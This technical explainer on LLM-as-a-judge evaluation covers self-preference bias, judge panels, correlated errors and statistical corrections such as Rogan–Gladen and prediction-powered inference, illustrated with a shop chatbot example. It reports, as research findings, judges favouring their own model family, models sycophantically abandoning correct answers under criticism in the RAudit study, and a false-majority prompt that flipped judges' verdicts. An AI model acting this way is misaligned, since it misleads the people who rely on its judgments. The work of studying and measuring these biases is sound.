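The corrected preference shows that Qwen's and Yi's judges favoured their own families by the same amount. It compares the points a family's answers got from their own judge with the points the same answers got from the other judges, so it is the first column of points minus the second (apart from rounding). The raw preference instead compares the points a judge gave its own family with the average it gave the other families. This makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look fair, because it doesn't account for the other judges also giving Qwen's answers the most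 points and Yi's the fewest.

The average corrected preference is 6.7 points. This slightly overstates the distance from a neutral judge, because the comparison judges also favour their own families and so give other families fewer points. On average, families received 55.1% of the points from their own judge, compared with the 50% a neutral judge would have given them.

Quality differences that people can see don't seem to explain the family effect. On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed, Awuni and colleagues added the human verdict to their statistical model, and the effect barely changed. The annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled, though, so they may have missed smaller differences. Familiarity is a more likely cause, because the judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the effect by 61%. These judges were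 poor, and their verdicts changed with the order of the responses in 55% of pairs, so a better judge may show a different amount of bias.

Another way to control for quality is to compare the judge's scores with a trusted standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgment from the score a judge gives its own answers. However, if a question is too hard for a judge to tell that its own answer is wrong, it may often choose that answer even without favouring itself.

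Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same better answer:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 33.5% of the time, which looks like strong self-preference. But it chose other models' wrong answers even more often, by 7.6 points. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B's apparent self-preference of 43.5% fell to 22.9 points, so some of it remained. (The paper's headline figure of 89.6% means different things in its abstract and introduction, so individual results are a better guide.)

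For Qwen 2.5, the corrected self-preference effect on AlpacaEval was about zero at 0.5 billion parameters and 11.9 points at 32 billion. Larger models may favour their own answers more, but answer quality could also explain the difference. The matching only ensures that both answers lost, and a large model's losing answer may still be better than the one that replaced it.

Some judges show no self-preference after such corrections. Of the ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between its scores for its own work and for other models' work, but nearly all the other judges also rated its work highly. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference overall, although judges varied a lot. Popov's results with current models also differed by judge.

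The shop can avoid family preference by choosing a judge from a model family that neither bot is built on. If it has to keep its present judge, it can have judges from two other families grade the same answers. Suppose the new bot wins 60% with the present judge but 53% with each of the others. Up to 7 points of its win rate may come from family preference, though the judges could also differ in skill. Human labels on the pairs where the judges disagree would show which explanation is right.

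### What changes when the judge changes

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) found that changing the judge can reverse the assessment of a model. They asked five models questions about cause and effect, criticised the answers, and let the models revise them. They called a model "sycophantic" if it abandoned more than a quarter of its correct answers and spoiled more answers than it fixed, and "discerning" if it did neither. GPT-4o judged the responses first, and then GPT-5.2 judged the same ones.

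With GPT-4o as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted as discerning. It abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers and fixed 30 more answers than it spoiled. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Claude counted as sycophantic, because it abandoned 33.3% and spoiled 11 more than it fixed. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also changed category, but Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o did not. The fixed cut-offs exaggerate some of these changes, but they can't explain the change in Claude's net result from +30 to −11.

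Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge hid Claude's sycophancy. This is plausible, but their main results don't compare either judge with human verdicts, so GPT-5.2 could be too strict. The experiment does show that a team can't treat a newer judge's scores as a continuation of the old ones.

Fixed thresholds are especially sensitive to a change of judge. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026), two judges scored about 1,000 official SAT maths questions from 1 to 5 on each of 24 criteria. A Gemini judge gave the top mark in 88% of cases and a GPT judge in 74.1%. A team that required top marks in 80% of cases would have accepted the questions with the Gemini judge and rejected them with the GPT judge. The judges also scored two sets of machine-written questions, and they agreed on how the three sets ranked.

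The shop should therefore keep a sample of old answers and have both judges score it before switching. If the new judge's pass rate on that sample is 6 points lower, a 6-point drop in next month's pass rate is not evidence that the bot has changed. The team should also use human labels to reset its 80% bar rather than carry it over.

### Ways to combine several judges

A team that doesn't trust any one judge can use a panel. Suppose five judges check the new bot's answer about the boots, and three pass it while two flag the wrong deadline.

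- Under a **majority vote**, the answer passes.
- Under **averaging**, the judges give scores instead of verdicts and the pipeline uses the mean. Averaging partly offsets differences in strictness, and it also dilutes a preference that only one judge has. If one of five judges gives the new bot 7 extra points, the average rises by 1.4.
- With **one criterion per judge**, one model checks the deadline, another checks the return instructions, and so on. This keeps an impression of one criterion from influencing the score on another, which seemed to happen in the study by Feuer and colleagues. But the judges don't check one another, so if the deadline judge is wrong, nothing corrects it.
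- Under a **minority veto**, a few objections are enough to flag an answer. If the threshold is two, the boots answer fails.

The choice of judges also affects the result. When Awuni and colleagues changed the mix of model families on their panel, 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes differed from those of a panel that represented all four families equally.

The case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that each member votes independently and is right more often than not. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each judge is usually wrong. If three independent judges each catch only 25% of bad answers, a majority catches about 16%.

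### Judges that pass nearly everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, found judges with this weakness. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models judged whether the feedback was valid. People also spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from six of the models. They found roughly 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it described code that wasn't in the program.

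Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25%, so they passed more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, at 53.5%, but also the lowest sensitivity, at 83.8%.

Jain and colleagues then compared the pass rates from different rules with the human pass rates. The table gives the largest error across the six models.

| Rule | Largest error in pass rate |
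|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing unreadable verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges, after the same repair | 2.8 points |

Cleaning the data helped the majority vote far more than adding judges did. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and standardising labels and matching verdicts to the right piece of feedback reduced this to 3.5%. The veto needed less cleaning because a missing verdict doesn't count as an objection.

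Even after the repair, the majority caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback and the veto caught 30.9%. If the 14 judges had each caught a quarter of it independently, a majority would have caught about 4% and the veto about 48%. The judges' errors were therefore not independent. Many judges caught the same obvious cases, which raised the majority's catch rate, but nearly all of them missed much of the rest, which limited how much the veto could catch.

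The veto's small error in the pass rate also makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are invalid. The veto fails about 23 of the invalid ones and, with a sensitivity of 95.5%, about 42 of the valid ones. It passes 93.5% overall, close to the true 92.5%, because the 52 or so invalid ones it passes are largely offset by the 42 valid ones it fails. The shop could use such a rule to estimate a pass rate, but as a filter it would let through more than two-thirds of the false deadlines, and most of the answers it blocked would be correct.

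The right number of objections depends on the judges and the task, so a team needs labelled examples to set it. Jain and colleagues used their human labels to choose a threshold of four objections from 14 judges. They also used those labels to correct the pass rate statistically, which reduced the largest error further.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose that n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error has one term for each judge and one for each ordered pair of judges:

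Var(average) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With k independent judges, the variance would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges with r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or about 1.7 here.

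In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured r for current models on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark where the better answer in each pair is known.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Average judge's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.64 | 87% | 88.2% |
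| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| All 6 Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All 11 models | 0.19 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet together they are worth less than one and a half independent judges. On a second dataset, about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the 71% average of the three judges. (The researchers counted the rare ties as errors.)

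Some of the correlation between judges' errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmark, because every judge that gets a mislabeled pair right will appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation among their open-weight judges, but those judges make many errors of their own. A judge that is 92% accurate makes so few errors that a small number of wrong labels could account for a good share of its apparent errors.

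A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts, either. The 11-model panel has the highest effective number because strong and weak models tend to fail on different pairs. But it is less accurate than the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok, since the weak models add many errors. According to the paper's introduction, the mixed panel is the most accurate combination, but this is true on the safety dataset and not on RewardBench.

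Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached similar conclusions with nine older judges from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had been labelled by 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A team needs labels to identify the best judge, but once it has them, using that judge alone can be cheaper and more accurate than using all nine.

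In Kohli's study, choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy improved the panel by at most 0.2 points.

Unanimous panels are also less reliable than they look. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. People may also disagree on some of these items. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The shop could therefore send split verdicts to a person first, but should also check some unanimous ones.

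Correlated votes can also make a difference between two bots look more certain than it is. If five judges compare the bots on 100 questions, their 500 votes cover only 100 questions. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges preferred one side. In up to 28% of the samples, depending on the category of question, the result was statistically significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each pair once. A team can avoid this by combining the votes on each question before calculating the uncertainty from the number of questions.

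### A bias that every judge shares

A panel doesn't remove a bias that all its judges share. If every judge adds 8 points to the new bot's score for its headings, the average is also 8 points too high, however many judges there are. A low error correlation doesn't rule out a shared bias, because correlation only measures whether errors rise and fall together from one answer to the next. Judges that all overrate every answer by the same amount can still have uncorrelated errors.

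The SAT questions may be an example. Both of An's judges scored the official, expert-vetted questions slightly lower on average than the machine-written ones. An suggests that the machine-written questions better match the style the judges prefer. Some official questions may also have lost information when a model extracted them from PDF files. In either case, the judges' agreement isn't good evidence that the machine-written questions are better.

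Methods that treat the panel's consensus as the standard have the same problem. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ten judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings. Its method trains a small network to move each judge's ratings towards the panel's average, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. This works when judges have different biases that partly cancel out. *UDA* warns that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the method may reinforce it.

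### Letting judges see one another's verdicts

Some teams have judges discuss an answer before they vote. A judge might then point out a clause on sale items that the others missed. But the votes are no longer independent, and one judge's confident mistake can spread to the others.

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues tested a simple version of this pressure on eight judges. They added to the prompt a false statement that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, which changed an average of 12.5% of the verdicts from right to wrong. The statement was about people's preferences rather than other judges' and gave no argument, so a real discussion could do more harm or less. A team that wants to use discussion can first collect and save each judge's vote in a separate call, then check against labelled answers whether the discussion corrects more verdicts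 than it spoils.

### A second model that looks for bias

The main proposal from Yang, Bao and colleagues, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is a Reasoning-based Bias Detector. It is a separate model that checks each verdict instead of voting:

1. The judge gives its verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, writes an analysis and labels the verdict as biased or not.
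3. If the label is "not biased", the verdict stands.
4. Otherwise, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The cycle repeats until the detector has no objection or the pipeline reaches a set limit.

The researchers trained detectors of four sizes on about 1,670 examples covering length, position, false majorities and emotional tone. The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the judges' accuracy by 18.5 points on average. The share of cases they judged correctly both with and without the added bias rose by 10.9 points. Simply telling Llama 3.1 70B to avoid each bias changed its results by −0.5 to +2.4 points.

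These gains come largely from artificial tests. In the length test, the correct option was a bare final answer to a maths problem, two tokens long on average, while the wrong one had 139 tokens of reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on this test rose from 20% to 92%. On pairs from LLMBar and JudgeBench, which the researchers had not built, the same detector raised average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. The 14-billion-parameter version produced gains of 5 to 11 points on those pairs.

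It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from detecting bias. On the length test, GPT-4o was 71.6% accurate on its own, 76.4% when it saw only the detector's label and 91.2% when it saw the full analysis. The analysis compares the two answers, so the detector may work mainly as a second judge that explains which answer is better. A team can test this by having another model of similar size judge the same pairs and checking whether its analysis helps GPT-4o as much.

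The detector added about 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a US cent per verdict, which is acceptable for a benchmark but may be too slow for a live filter. It also depends on the judge revising biased verdicts after a warning, and larger judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 more often kept them. For the shop's false deadlines, a second judge that compares the date with the refund policy is probably more useful than a detector trained on length and tone.

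## Correcting the reported score with human-labelled examples

Human labels can reveal a bias that a panel misses because all its judges share it. Suppose staff at the shop grade 200 answers that the judge has also graded. The team can then use this sample to correct the pass rate for the answers that nobody checked. The correction assumes that the human labels are accurate, so the team needs to check their quality separately.

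### Deriving the correction

Let θ be the share of a bot's answers that are truly acceptable and p the share that the judge passes. Write q₁ for the judge's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the acceptable answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − q₀ of the unacceptable ones:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives the correction:

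θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. In their example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gave two bots raw pass rates of 60% and 84%, when their true rates were 50% and 90%. The formula recovers the true rates: (0.60 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5 and (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.9. This judge's raw rate is right only for a bot with a true rate of 75%, where wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out.

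The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is Youden's J, the rate at which the judge passes acceptable answers minus the rate at which it passes unacceptable ones. A perfect judge has J = 1. If J = 0, the judge passes both kinds equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about the bot. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, roughly what Jain and colleagues found for feedback on student programs, has a J of 0.21.

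The same method works with more than two grades, but the team then has to estimate, for answers that deserve each grade, how often the judge gives every possible grade. Six grades require 36 estimates, so the team needs many more labels. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades first.

### Why the interval widens

If the judge passes 600 of 1,000 answers, the usual 95% margin of error is 3 points, and a team would report 57% to 63%. For the bot with a true rate of 50%, that interval is precise and wrong. The corrected rate needs an interval that also allows for errors in the estimates of q₀ and q₁. If the labelled sample has m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable answers, and the judge scores n other answers, the variance is approximately

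Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The first term comes from the choice of test answers and the other two from the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues also add one or two imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

With 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers in the labelled sample, the corrected rate in this example is 50%, give or take about 10 points. Having the judge score more answers would hardly narrow this margin, because even an unlimited number would remove only the first term and leave a margin of about 9 points.

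The interval widens as q₀ + q₁ approaches 1 because the judge becomes less responsive to real differences. When the true pass rate rises by 10 points, the raw rate rises by only 10 × J points. Dividing by J corrects for this but also magnifies the sampling error. With q₀ = q₁ = 0.6, J is 0.2, and the same 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers give a margin of about 37 points.

Which answers people label also matters. If most of a bot's answers are acceptable, an error in q₁ affects the corrected score more than an error in q₀, so more of the labels should go to acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues propose first labelling about ten acceptable and ten unacceptable answers, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. But a team can't build the sample by picking answers that the judge failed, because that would overstate the judge's specificity.

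Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes for six old models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample, corrected the win rates on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

Noise from a small labelled sample can also make a correct ranking wrong. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates put the six models in the correct order in 86% of repetitions, but the rates corrected with a small sample did so in only 46%. When 40% of the votes served as labels, the corrected rates did better, at 75% against 61% for the raw rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never gave the correct order, while the rates corrected with the small sample gave it in 37% of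 repetitions.

A team with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the human pass rate on those 200 answers. In the example, that rate has a margin of 7 points, compared with 10 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than a human-only estimate from the same number of labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, even with unlimited judge calls. At 90%, the correction is better only for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tried, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where judges agree with people more.

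### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula does worse than human grading alone because it uses the 200 labelled answers only to estimate the judge's error rates. Those answers also contain direct information about the bot's pass rate, which the formula does not use.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses both. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones:

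θ = average judge verdict + average of (human verdict − judge verdict)

Suppose the judge passes 60% of the 1,000 unlabelled answers. On the labelled sample, it passes 120 of 200 and people pass 100, so the average difference is −10 points. Adding this to the judge's 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50%. The team doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and the method works just as well for scores from 1 to 5.

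A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and adds a weighted adjustment:

θ = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the human average alone. The team picks the λ that gives the corrected score the smallest estimated variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. The table compares the options for the running example, using standard variance formulas.

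| Method | Estimate (true rate 50%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge pass rate, 1,000 answers | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 50% | ±10.3 |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| PPI | 50% | ±6.8 |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±5.7 |

In this case, staff would have to label about 90 more answers to get from 6.9 to 5.7 points without the judge's 1,000 verdicts.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method of this kind can be for pass-or-fail verdicts. They assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers whose pass rate the team wants to know.

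They also tried the methods on real Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of each set as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which makes the Rogan–Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. The comparison omits averaging the labels alone, which would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points with the 41 to 49 labels in each set. With J between 0.14 and 0.46, the judges seem to have added no precision.

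With so few labels, another option is to limit the estimated error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* fits the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps each error rate inside a range calculated from the labelled sample. For example, if the judge caught 14 of 20 bad answers, its specificity must be between roughly 57% and 79%. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. The mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with other methods, and up to 30% lower when the fit treated answers separately according to the judge's confidence. A 9% reduction is about what 10% more labels would give, so the basic version is a modest gain.

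### When the labelled answers come from somewhere else

PPI's advantage depends on having human labels for answers from the bot being assessed. Suppose the shop labelled answers from an old bot with a true pass rate of 50% and wants to assess a new bot with a true pass rate of 90%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for both. It overrated the old bot by 10 points, so PPI subtracts 10 points from the new bot's raw rate of 84% and gets 74%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 90%.

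A judge's average error depends on the mix of good and bad answers, even when its two error rates stay the same. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan–Gladen, because teams often label one set of answers and reuse those labels for months while the bot changes.

However, the formula works for the new answers only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the answers' length or style might change them. For example, the judge may miss more of the new bot's wrong answers if they have neat headings and a friendly tone.

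### Sharing one correction between two bots

In a hypothetical example, systems A and B both give acceptable answers 60% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of the acceptable answers from each. But it rejects 60% of A's unacceptable answers and only 50% of B's.

| | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Sensitivity (q₁) | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Specificity (q₀) | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
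| Raw pass rate | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| Corrected with each system's own values | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Corrected with A's values | 60% | 68% | 8 points |

B's raw rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.74. Correcting it with B's own sensitivity and specificity gives (0.74 + 0.5 − 1)/0.4 = 0.60, while using A's gives (0.74 + 0.6 − 1)/0.5 = 0.68. Using A's values for both doubles the false gap between A and B, which is worse than making no correction.

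The doubling follows from the formula. When both systems share the same q₀ and q₁, subtracting one corrected rate from the other leaves

θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J

Here J is 0.5, so the correction doubles any gap. This is right for a true gap, because an imperfect judge shrinks it, but the formula also doubles a gap that the judge created.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this failure in real data. The paper compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges received each model's reasoning without its final answer and assessed whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample, and the rest served as the test. The shared correction used labels for Qwen only, as a team might when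 it has labels for its current model but none for a challenger.

The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Method | Maths (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Engineering (true lead +1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 | −12.7 | +9.3 |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) |
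| Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) |
| PPI++, labels for both models | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

The shared correction multiplied the raw gap by about 2 to 2.5 in every subject. In biology, it turned a true lead of 5 points into an apparent deficit of 33, with an interval far from zero. Separate corrections avoided this confident error but needed twice as many labels and gave very wide intervals. PPI++ did best overall, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models.

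PPI++ still overestimated Gemma's lead in biology. Fiedler puts this down to the poor judge, whose J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, but an unrepresentative labelled third of the questions seems a likelier cause. PPI++ gives a poor judge little weight and relies on the labels instead. All the biology results come from one random split of the questions, and the overestimate was almost the same (+13.7) with the second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

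A judge can get the gap between two models right while getting both pass rates wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large passed about 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were right. Both pass rates were 39 points too high, so the raw gap was almost exactly right, but either rate alone would have badly misled a team that requires a minimum pass rate.

### Checking whether a correction can be trusted

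Fiedler recommends that teams check whether J is large enough for a stable estimate, and whether it differs between the two systems (a difference he calls ΔJ), before relying on a corrected score. In his simulations, where the true gap was 5 points and one system's J was 0.3, the shared correction became steadily worse as ΔJ grew. By ΔJ = 0.3, it was more biased than the raw scores, and its interval contained the true gap less often.

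Neither check proves that sharing a correction is safe. For the maths questions, the interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident false lead.

ΔJ also has a blind spot that matters for the shop. Fiedler derives the error that arises when a bot borrows another bot's correction:

error = [ θ × (difference in q₁) − (1 − θ) × (difference in q₀) ] / J

Each difference is the bot's own value minus the borrowed one, and J is calculated from the borrowed values. Suppose the judge passes more of the new bot's answers, good and bad alike, because they have headings. Its sensitivity is 10 points higher for the new bot, and its specificity is 10 points lower. J is then the same for both bots (ΔJ = 0), but the two parts of the formula add up. With J = 0.5, the error is 0.1/0.5, or 20 points.

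The engineering results resemble this case. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but Mistral Large's specificity was 64% for Gemma and 80% for Qwen, while its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. A team should therefore compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately between its bots, as well as J. This requires labels for both bots, so a shared correction reduces labelling only later, if the error rates are stable enough to reuse.

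Fiedler's advice on reporting covers the rest of what a reader needs to judge the result:

- whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method;
- whether the systems shared a labelled sample, and how large it was;
- intervals, with a statement of which sources of error they include;
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, and ΔJ for a comparison, all with intervals.

To compare two systems, he calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the questions, keeping both systems' answers to each question together because a hard question tends to lower both scores. When the checks look bad, he recommends making a weaker claim instead of trying other methods until one gives the desired result.

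### Reusing labels from earlier models

A team that tests a new model every few weeks may not be able to label answers from each one. Jain and colleagues, whose 14 models judged one another's feedback on student programs, use labels from older models to estimate the pass rates of new ones. Their regression starts from the same equation as the Rogan–Gladen correction, with one copy for each pair of generator i and judge j:

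P_ij = g_i × v_j⁺ + (1 − g_i)(1 − v_j⁻)

P_ij is the share of generator i's feedback that judge j passes, g_i is the share that is truly valid, and v_j⁺ and v_j⁻ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Fourteen generators and 14 judges give 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns. A fitting procedure looks for the unknown values that best reproduce both the observed pass rates and the human labels.

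The labels are essential even though there are far more observations than unknowns. If every generator were a little worse and every judge correspondingly more lenient, all 196 pass rates would be unchanged, so human labels are the only way to distinguish the two situations.

With labels for five generators, the regression's largest error in the estimated pass rate was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. It did not need the repairs to unreadable verdicts that the majority vote had needed. According to AICET's project web page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, labels for even one generator were enough for the regression to beat every voting rule.

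The method assumes that each judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every generator, which was not true for Fiedler's models. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and defend it with their results, which cover one task and six labelled generators. Four of the six had true pass rates within a point of each other, but the other two make the test fairer, because guessing the average of the other five generators would have been wrong by 7 points for GPT-4. Errors may also partly cancel across 14 judges, which a team with one judge can't count on. Before relying on old labels, the shop could hold back one bot it has already labelled, predict its pass rate from the others and compare the prediction with the human rate.

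### Why a corrected average does not help a gate

These methods don't change individual verdicts, so they don't help a gate that decides whether to release each answer. If the judge passes 740 of system B's 1,000 answers, and the corrected estimate is that only about 600 are acceptable, the gate would still release all 740.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 540 | 60 | 600 |
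| Truly unacceptable | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The shop can use the estimated error rates to predict how such a gate would perform. Of every 740 answers the gate released, 200 (27%) would be unacceptable, and it would block 60 good answers for every 200 bad ones. To reduce these errors, the shop has to improve the verdicts themselves or have a person read the answers before they go out.

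## Auditing the judge itself

The shop has to know what kinds of errors its judge makes before it can improve the verdicts. It can't learn this from the share of verdicts that match the staff's labels, because two judges can each match on 90% of answers when one misses false deadlines and the other gives plainly formatted answers lower scores. An audit can distinguish them by using tests where the team knows in advance how a sound judge would behave.

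| Test | Input | Calculation | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The same answers, judged at least three times with the same prompt | Share of answers that get the same verdict every time | Single verdicts are noisy, or the rubric is ambiguous |
| Agreement with people | A random sample of answers that staff have labelled | Kappa, sensitivity and specificity | The judge is more lenient or stricter than the staff, or applies another standard |
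| Known answers | Answers that the refund policy makes right or wrong | Share of each kind that the judge gets right | The judge can't do the task or lacks the information for it |
| Harmless edits | Answers before and after a change of layout or word order | Share of verdicts that stay the same | Form affects the verdict |
| Harmful edits | Answers before and after someone changes a date or drops a condition | Share of verdicts that change from pass to fail | The judge misses errors |

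Repeated runs come first because the later tests need them as a baseline. If 5% of verdicts change when the judge is rerun on identical inputs, a 5% change after an edit is probably noise.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a shorter procedure that Google recommended in October 2026. A team has the judge score the same output several times, compares its scores with those of human experts using a chance-corrected measure, and then uses more than one judge. The judges can each score a single criterion, or at least two different models can score the same output. Google suggests that growing disagreement between the models can be an early sign of a deteriorating judge, before any human review.

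The first two parts match the first two rows of the table. The third can give a useful warning, but two judges will still agree if both miss the clause on sale items. The procedure Lagonsin describes includes no known answers or deliberate edits, so the shop would have to add those to find out whether its judge detects a wrong date.

### Repeated runs

This test needs no labels. The shop judges the same 200 answers three times and counts how many get the same verdict all three times. It should switch off caching, since a stored reply always matches, and keep the temperature it uses in production. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than 95% of repeated verdicts matched at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

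One study compares the repeatability of LLM judges with their agreement and bias, using 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks and about 541,000 verdicts. It measured agreement by comparing each judge's verdicts with the benchmark labels, and repeatability by running 16 of the judges three to five times on every item. It also tested all 21 for position and length bias on MT-Bench.

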